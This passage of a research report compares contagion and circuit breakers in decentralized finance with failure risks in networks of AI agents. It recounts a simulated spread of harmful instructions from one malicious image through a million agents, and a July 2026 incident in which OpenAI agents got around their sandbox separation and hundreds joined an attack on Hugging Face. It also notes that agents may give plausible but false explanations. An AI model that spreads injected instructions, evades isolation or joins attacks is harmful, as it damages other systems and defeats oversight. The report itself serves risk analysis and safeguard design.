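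Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can work if there is a delay before an agent's order is executed. They count such a delay as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. Their advice to limit dangerous permissions in advance is sound, but their claim that monitoring is powerless holds only for acts that are both instant and without warning.

### Parameters without data

Nagaraj and Lee chose their parameters to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from real agents. Their simulations mainly check the algebra. For example, a simulation with 2,048 agents gave an expected shortfall of 0.752, close to the predicted 0.75, but it used the same assumptions as the formula.

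The probability of a shared failure is the most important number and probably the hardest to estimate, since a group of agents may have had only one such failure or none. Researchers also cannot tell from total losses whether agents failed because of a shared flaw, contagion or mutual influence. They would need experiments to separate these causes, for example by changing which agents can communicate. DeFi has much better records, which is one reason to use it as a model for AI agents, but the two differ in several ways that affect what researchers can learn from those records.

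### Public contracts and unpredictable agents

Anyone can read a lending contract and calculate what it will do at a given price. Depositors in one vault, for example, could have worked out their maximum exposure to USR before the attack on it. Nobody can do this for an AI agent by reading its instructions. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study funded by Microsoft, that the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means and can change them as it learns more. They also warn that an agent's explanation of its decision may be plausible but false.

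Permissions provide a cruder limit. If a company has 1,000 agents and its bank lets each spend no more than $500 a day, they can spend at most $500,000 a day, whatever they do. The bank has to enforce the limit, because an agent might ignore an instruction to stay within it. A spending limit doesn't stop agents from leaking data or deleting files, and technical barriers can fail, as OpenAI's sandboxes did.

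However, DeFi is less transparent than its public code suggests. The blockchain could not show Stream Finance's losses with an outside fund manager, or whether the reserves behind msUSD were intact.

### Links that form while agents run

DeFi users can combine contracts in new ways at any time, but the blockchain records each transaction. AI agents can form links that nobody records. Reed and colleagues note that an agent can recruit other AI systems, including untrustworthy ones, as assistants while it works.

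*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad review, adds that agents may prefer to deal with other AI systems because they respond faster or cost less. A few systems could then become more central than anyone intended. A developer's update could also accidentally connect or disconnect a vast number of applications. A map of contacts like the one in the contagion example could therefore soon be out of date.

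For now, though, many companies rarely connect their agents on purpose, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government. The report drew on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. A customer-service agent might hand a query to a specialist agent, but it usually passed on the full original context, and often only one agent was active at a time. Coding tools were an exception, because they start several agents to work in parallel. Agents belonging to different employees could also affect one another through shared documents and calendars.

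This suggests that faults have fewer ways to spread between companies' agents than between DeFi protocols. The consultations covered only a selection of businesses in mid-2026, and Reid and colleagues expect more links as agents do more kinds of work.

Laboratory results show how fast a fault could travel if agents were more connected. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which a single malicious image spread harmful instructions through up to a million simulated agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, it reaches a million in 20 steps.

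Language models can also distort information as they pass it on, whereas a contract passes on a price exactly. In a test described in the same review, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first it correctly answered about 96% of factual questions about the articles, but by the eighth rewrite it answered fewer than 60% correctly. Current models would probably lose less, but the test shows that small errors can add up along a chain and cause agents to fail without a faulty input or an attacker.

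### Money, leverage and panic

DeFi losses are financial, so someone with enough money can cover them. Binance reimbursed traders after October 2025, while MakerDAO's voters chose not to compensate borrowers in 2020. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a financial reserve cannot make up for the worst harm from AI agents. Money does not make leaked medical records private again, and there is no agreed dollar value for an exposed record. DeFi is therefore a poor guide to how bad a failure could be in a setting such as a hospital. However, many everyday mistakes by agents are easier to reverse than a blockchain payment, since a company can restore an earlier version of its code or cancel an order.

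People caused much of the damage in DeFi. In April 2026, lenders withdrew about 43 times as much from Aave in two days as the attacker had borrowed. In October 2025, more than a million traders had bet with borrowed money before the automated selling began. An agent that writes code has no deposit to withdraw and no loan that can become unsafe. Agents that manage savings could join a run, perhaps faster than people would, but experiments have given conflicting results on how readily they follow a crowd. The totals lost in DeFi are therefore a poor guide to the likely size of failures among AI agents.

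The American stock market's flash crash of May 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, raises a similar problem. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

Some DeFi failures depended less on panic, which makes them more comparable to failures of AI agents. In 2023, for example, MakerDAO's swap contract followed a fixed rule that passed the fall in USDC's price on to DAI. An AI agent could do similar damage if it followed a rigid instruction and no one checked its work.

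### Can agents catch what contracts cannot?

Venus's contract kept accepting LUNA at the frozen price because its code didn't compare that price with any other. An AI agent in the same position might have checked an exchange or read the news. Even imperfect checks could greatly reduce contagion. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of passing on a fault meant that each case led to 1.6 new ones. If the receiving agents caught half of these faults, the chance would fall to 10%, each case would lead to 0.8 new ones, and the outbreak would die out.

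This works only if agents do not all miss the same faults, but the error studies found that models often make the same mistakes. In an earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) also warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently.

An agent's flexibility also makes it vulnerable in ways a contract is not. A convincing message might lead an agent to make an exception, but it cannot make a lending contract waive its collateral rules. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed both the benefit and the risk of this flexibility, since at least one of OpenAI's agents refused to take part while hundreds joined in.

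### How strong is the case for the comparison?

The case for learning from DeFi rests mainly on speed and copying. Reid and colleagues (2026) argue that a failure among AI agents can spread faster than people can intervene, and that one flaw can appear in every copy of an agent. Companies are used to employees who think independently, so their usual oversight may not work on agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that few organizations can afford to build the leading models. Agents that look unrelated may therefore run on the same model and react to the same signal in the same way.

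DeFi has shown, with real money at stake, that parts can each work as designed and still cause a failure together. In April 2026, for example, Aave's contracts followed their rules when they lent ether against unbacked rsETH. The 2025 Gradient Institute report makes the same point about AI, warning that a group of safe agents is not necessarily a safe group.

A skeptic could argue that the comparison is unnecessary or too narrow. Ordinary software failures are a closer match for shared flaws, and the LiteLLM attacks are a direct example because they hit AI companies. Contagion in DeFi usually passed through debts, collateral and shared pools of cash, which most AI agents do not have, so the comparison might apply only to the few that trade or lend. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* acknowledges that research on runaway interactions among AI systems comes mainly from small, abstract games.

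This objection is convincing about the size of the losses but less convincing about how they spread. Records of a software outage usually show who lost service, while DeFi's records also show how other automated systems responded and made things worse. During the attack on USR, for example, an automatic tool kept refilling markets that traders were draining. Even without any borrowing or panic, a company's payment agent could make the same mistake by topping up an account each time a faulty purchasing agent emptied it.

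The comparison is strongest for agents that can move money or change shared systems without approval. It is much weaker for agents whose work a person reviews before it takes effect. Such review was still common among the businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026.

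## Which circuit breakers worked

DeFi contracts execute transactions without human review, so their users depend on circuit breakers to limit the damage. Between 2020 and 2026, limits set before a crisis usually worked better than pauses ordered during one, because people rarely responded before most of the money had moved. Some breakers made losses worse by stopping the wrong part of the system.

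### The record in DeFi

In this table, a breaker acted in time if it took effect before most of the damage it could have prevented.

| Kind | Example | In time? | What it stopped | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit set in advance | Aave's supply cap for rsETH, 2026 | Partly | More rsETH deposits in one market | Too high, and the attacker also borrowed elsewhere |
| Limit set in advance | Morpho's isolated markets, 2026 | Yes | Spread of rsETH losses to other lenders | Heavier losses for each exposed lender |
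| Limit set in advance | MakerDAO's daily swap limit, 2023 | Yes | More swaps of falling USDC for DAI | Less support for USDC's price |
| Delay | MakerDAO's one-hour price delay, 2020 | Partly | Liquidation of borrowers who used the time to repay | Some liquidations after the price had recovered |
| Delay | 20-day wait to leave Aave's insurance fund, 2026 | Yes | Withdrawal of most of the fund's ether | Members could not leave quickly |
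| Automatic halt | Minimum price in Chainlink's LUNA feed, 2022 | Yes | Only the price updates | A shortfall of about $14.2 million at Venus |
| Pause by people | Kelp's pause, 2026 | Partly | Two more releases, worth about $200 million | Honest users could not use Kelp either |
| Pause by people | Aave's freeze of ether, 2026 | No | Very little | Blocked deposits that would have helped lenders withdraw |
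| Pause by people | Venus's pause, 2022 | No | Further borrowing against LUNA | Stopped the whole protocol |
| Oracle change | Aave's price cut for rsETH, 2026 | No | Nothing, but it allowed Aave to seize collateral | 18 days late |
| Loss-sharing | Hyperliquid's auto-deleveraging, 2025 | Yes | Some forced sales on the open market | Took too much from winning traders and could break hedges |
| Outside rescue | US guarantee of bank deposits, 2023 | After two days | The run on USDC | Required the government to protect uninsured deposits |
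| Outside rescue | DeFi United, 2026 | After weeks | Lasting losses for rsETH holders | Aave's pools still had a deficit in September |

Kelp took 46 minutes to pause and Venus almost six hours, while the rsETH attacker filled Aave's supply cap in 15 minutes. Kelp's pause was still valuable because it stopped further tokens at their source, whereas Aave could only freeze its own markets.

Chainlink's minimum price did the most direct harm, but it would have protected lenders if Venus's contract had refused new loans whenever a price reached its limit.

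Delays helped when they slowed withdrawals but did harm when they slowed emergency repairs, as when MakerDAO lowered its swap limit in 2023. A sensible compromise is to let keyholders stop an activity immediately but make them wait before changing its rules. MakerDAO adopted a version of this for liquidations after the 2020 crash.

This record probably understates how well circuit breakers work. These cases are well known because the losses were large, and few people study the small losses that remain when a breaker stops an attack early.

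### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The most persuasive example of an automatic halt comes from the Flash Crash in American markets. The halt paused trading in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract on the Chicago exchange CME.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes the final official report. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund manager began using an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell about 900 in the next. If fast traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, it would sell 1,800, even though no new buyers had appeared.

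In about 15 seconds just before the halt, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Waiting buy orders had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to $58 million.

At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's system paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The CFTC and SEC staff's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) attributes the pause to the risk of a cascade of traders' stop-loss orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level. The system calculated that the latest price would set off many of these orders in succession and carry the price outside a preset range of six points in either direction, so it halted trading before that happened instead of waiting for the price to fall by a fixed percentage.

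Selling pressure eased after the pause, buyers returned and the price rose. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping. CME Group pointed out that shares had moved almost exactly with the futures until the pause, but kept falling after the futures had stopped. This comparison is good evidence that the pause helped, although CME had an interest in defending its own breaker. The comparison also covers only one event, and the futures might have recovered a little later without the pause.

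DeFi lenders could try a similar trigger, since the public ledger shows the price at which each loan becomes unsafe. They would also need to estimate how far each forced sale would move the price, which is harder because buyers can withdraw during a crash.

The crash in individual shares showed that circuit breakers can cause trouble when firms, each following prudent limits, all stop trading at once. Many trading firms' programs shut down automatically after sharp price moves, which left fewer buyers while staff checked for faulty data and excessive losses. Some shares traded for a penny, and exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. According to FOW, the regulators concluded that one firm's withdrawal might do little harm, but many withdrawing at once could cause a crisis.

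Market participants also disagreed about a mechanism at the New York Stock Exchange that slowed trading in falling shares. Some told the regulators that it pushed orders to other exchanges with too few buyers. Others thought it gave buyers time to arrive and absorb the selling. In June 2010, exchanges began to halt trading in a share across all American markets for five minutes if its price changed by 10% within five minutes.

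### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A halt prevents people from selling, so they may hurry to sell when they expect one. Economists call this the magnet effect because the rush pulls the price toward the level that triggers the halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this behavior. An investor stuck with shares during a halt cannot respond to news, which makes the shares riskier to hold. Some investors therefore sell early, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. The paper also examines E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and finds that volatility, trading volume and the risk of sharp falls all grew as the market approached a halt. But prices usually get close to a halt on days of very bad news, when trading would be volatile anyway.

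China's experience provides a better comparison. On 1 January 2016, regulators began halting trading for 15 minutes when a major share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. Both halts occurred on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market reached the 7% limit about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the system on 8 January, after four trading days.

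In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared those days with an earlier period that had no such halts. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a halt, but only when the breakers were in force. The general downward trend and ordinary volatility did not increase. Demand to trade rose while the supply of waiting orders stayed about the same. The comparison supports a magnet effect, though four days are too few to rule out other causes. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed price adjustment.

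American markets halted four times in March 2020, each time for 15 minutes after a 7% fall. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the stock exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and selling pressure eased afterwards. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, also found lower trading volume and more stability before most halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility right after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

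These results are weaker evidence against a magnet effect than they seem. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had little time to anticipate them. The working group, made up of exchanges and a regulator with advice from trading firms, concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Chen was less convinced that the halts were needed, telling Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that he saw no obvious signs of malfunction as prices approached the limits.

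The design probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. After China's first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop investors from selling for the rest of the day, whereas after an American halt, prices had to fall another six points to trigger a second 15-minute pause. Chen recommends wider limits in more volatile markets, so a 5% limit would be a poor choice for most crypto assets. He also suggests looking for signs that trading has broken down, instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* offers theoretical support for a similar idea, finding that a halt triggered by volatility reduces the magnet effect.

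Limits on withdrawals may cause the same kind of rush. Suppose depositors have $1 billion in a protocol that allows only $250 million in withdrawals a day. Anyone who fears a loss has reason to try to get out on the first day, even if they would have waited without the limit. In March 2023, traders used up MakerDAO's daily swap limit two days in a row.

### Automatic breakers proposed for DeFi

No authority can halt every DeFi exchange. Many exchange contracts cannot be changed, so users could keep trading on an old version after developers released one with a circuit breaker. In the 2026 talk *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi*, Vander Vos of Circle, the issuer of USDC, therefore proposed building the breaker into the token itself.

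The token's contract would store a time before which it rejects all transfers. When a breaker trips, the contract sets this time to five minutes in the future. Vander Vos suggests three ways to trigger it:

- The contract could check an oracle before every transfer. This would react fastest but make each transfer slower and more expensive.
- An outside service could watch prices and trigger the halt. This would cost users less, but an attacker who controlled the service could freeze the token.
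- The contract could check at intervals, such as after a set time or volume of trades. It would miss a crash between checks, and an attacker might keep trades small enough to avoid one.

The design is untested, and developers would have to solve some problems before using it. On Ethereum, rejecting a transaction normally cancels every change it made, so a contract that set the halt time and rejected the transfer in the same transaction could erase the halt. Company-run exchanges record most trades in their own accounts without moving the token, so its price could keep falling there during the halt.

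While collateral was frozen, liquidators could not seize it and borrowers could not add more. A five-minute freeze would usually be too short to expose lenders to losses. In the worked example of an Aave loan, the price could fall 16% after liquidation became possible and the collateral would still cover the debt and the liquidator's bonus. Repeated freezes during a steep fall could still delay liquidation until the price had dropped further than that.

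ERC-7265, a draft Ethereum standard from 2023, would limit withdrawals instead of trading. When too much of a token leaves a protocol in a set period, the contract either rejects further withdrawals or holds them temporarily. Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* reports the proposers' finding that sudden outflows of more than 25% were rare except during attacks. The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* explains that developers could set a different limit for each asset.

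In the rsETH attack, the copies of rsETH on other blockchains represented claims on 163,183 ether, or about 152,500 rsETH. The attacker took 116,500 rsETH from the bridge, about three-quarters of that total. A 25% limit on the bridge would have blocked or delayed this release.

The same 25% limit would have done little for Aave's main ether pool. The attacker borrowed about $122 million there, roughly 2% of the pool, which implies a total of about $6 billion. Lenders could withdraw only $689 million, or about 11%, because the rest was on loan, so the pool would have run out of cash before the limit took effect. A limit of 25% of the available cash would have stopped withdrawals at $172 million. The attacker's loans alone would not have reached that amount, so this limit would mainly have stopped the lenders who rushed to withdraw afterwards.

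### Objections and replies

A breaker that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks every hour and has a 0.01% chance of tripping by mistake each time, which comes to 8,760 × 0.0001, or about 0.9 false alarms a year. If real attacks happen once in ten years, it would stop honest users about nine times for each attack. Meir Bank, who co-wrote ERC-7265, acknowledged this problem to Blockworks and said that developers could adjust the settings to reduce it. But looser settings let more attacks through, so each protocol has to weigh false alarms against missed attacks.

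Attackers might also trip a breaker on purpose. *(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum*, by a security reviewer, calls breakers a denial-of-service feature, meaning they give people a way to shut the system down. For more than seven years, the reviewer's team had treated anything that could stop a protocol as a vulnerability. An attacker who froze a token during a crash could keep borrowers from adding collateral, then compete to liquidate them when transfers resumed.

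Deliberately triggering an ERC-7265 circuit breaker is expensive if an attacker must remove a quarter of a protocol's money. The limit should apply to withdrawals minus deposits, so that an attacker cannot reach it by moving the same money in and out. A price trigger is easier to abuse if it depends on a thinly traded market, where a small sale can move the price.

A halt locks honest users out of their money, but it may also prevent them from losing it. A short delay with a fixed end is easier to justify than an open-ended freeze.

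Someone may also need the power to end a halt or correct a false alarm. Philippe Dumonet, who co-wrote ERC-7265, argued that this adds no new central control to most protocols, because their developers or voters can already change the contracts. His argument is reasonable for those protocols but doesn't cover the few that nobody can change. The risk also depends on what keyholders can do. The power to pause withdrawals for an hour is much less dangerous than the power to move users' money, which Arbitrum's Security Council used in 2026 to recover stolen ether.

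Spillover to other protocols is the hardest problem. A circuit breaker can protect one protocol while causing forced sales in another. Suppose the borrower in the worked example keeps stablecoins in another protocol to pay down the Aave loan if it nears liquidation. If that protocol pauses withdrawals, the borrower can't repay in time and loses $3,750 to the liquidation bonus.

Stock exchanges reduce this problem by halting together, but even they struggle to coordinate. In March 2020, CME learned from a conference call that shares had stopped trading, then halted its own contracts by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays. CME later changed its overnight limit from 5% to 7% to match the stock market.

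Vander Vos proposes automatically sending a halt to every blockchain that has a copy of the token. This would close some gaps, but it would rely on the same kind of messages that an attacker forged to steal rsETH, so a forged message could freeze the token everywhere. Tokens would also need rules for loans that involve different assets, since freezing the collateral but not the borrowed coin could leave one side of the market unable to exit.

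### Which breakers could work for AI agents?

A limit on an agent's actions per hour works even when nobody has noticed a fault:

largest loss = limit per hour × hours until someone responds

If a company's agents can spend a combined $10,000 an hour and staff take 77 minutes to respond, the time Aave took in 2026, the company loses at most about $12,800. The limit has to cover the whole group, because separate limits for 1,000 agents can add up to a large sum. Kohli's simulation reduced severe selling by combining a cap on AI savings managers' share of trading with varied risk rules and slower trading, so it does not show how much the cap contributed.

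Even a company-wide limit may not stop companies from herding. A marketing executive interviewed by IT Brew imagined retailers' AI agents rushing to order 12 months of stock from China after tariff news. He said such marketplaces have no circuit breakers. Each order could fit the retailer's budget while the combined demand pushed up prices for everyone. A marketplace could limit total orders, but this is still only a suggestion, and buyers might rush to order before the limit took effect.

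Nagaraj and Lee find that, in theory, isolating groups of agents from each other can keep a fault from spreading, but OpenAI's agents found a way around their separation in July 2026. That incident tested only one set of barriers, so it doesn't show that stronger ones would fail. Morpho's isolated markets contained the rsETH losses, but language models are better than lending contracts at finding unexpected ways around barriers. Isolation also doesn't protect against a flaw that every group already has.

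Irreversible steps can already be delayed, because the software around a model can require approval before the agent acts, as Reid and colleagues explain. But people may not keep up when many agents fail together. If 1,000 agents each request one approval and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, the last agent waits more than eight hours. Reid and colleagues list this kind of overload as a risk. Requests should therefore expire if nobody approves them, except where inaction would be more dangerous.

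Nagaraj and Lee prefer removing an agent's dangerous powers to monitoring their use, because monitoring cannot undo an irreversible act. They also argue that detectors must keep improving as attackers do, while no attacker can persuade an agent to delete a database if it lacks the power to do so. Their argument is theoretical and depends on the agent being unable to regain that power through another tool.

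Researchers have more directly tested the use of a second model from a different source as a check, but Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing model families made little difference to how often both checkers accepted a false statement. Companies should therefore choose a second model by measuring which mistakes it shares with the first, not by who developed it. The second model also needs the power to block an action. Where possible, it should have its own source of information, because two models relying on the same source could both accept the same false report.

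Staggered updates give a company time to find a fault before every agent has it. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a common shock that hits the whole group at once, so spreading it over several days removes some of the danger. The benefit depends on how quickly the fault becomes visible. Suppose it causes a noticeable error in one out of 100 agents each day:

| Agents updated first | Chance of noticing the fault within a day |
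|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

These are calculations, not results from real agents, and they assume that agents fail independently. A small trial on a quiet day could miss a fault that appears only during a market crash. Urgent security fixes need a faster schedule, because agents remain exposed until they receive them.

Companies should avoid giving all their agents the same shutdown rule. In 2010, many trading firms stopped buying at once because their programs reacted to the same fall in prices. If AI agents that stop fraud or supply emergency cash all shut down on the same warning, people could lose that help when they need it most. Varying the thresholds would spread out the shutdowns, but some agents would then run longer after a real fault.

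The available breakers also depend on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organization, systems that several organizations share under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. An organization that runs the whole system can switch off all of its agents. In a shared system, the members need to agree in advance on who can order a halt and how each member will carry it out. On the open internet, no one has the authority to order a halt, so an organization can only limit what its own agents do and refuse requests from others.
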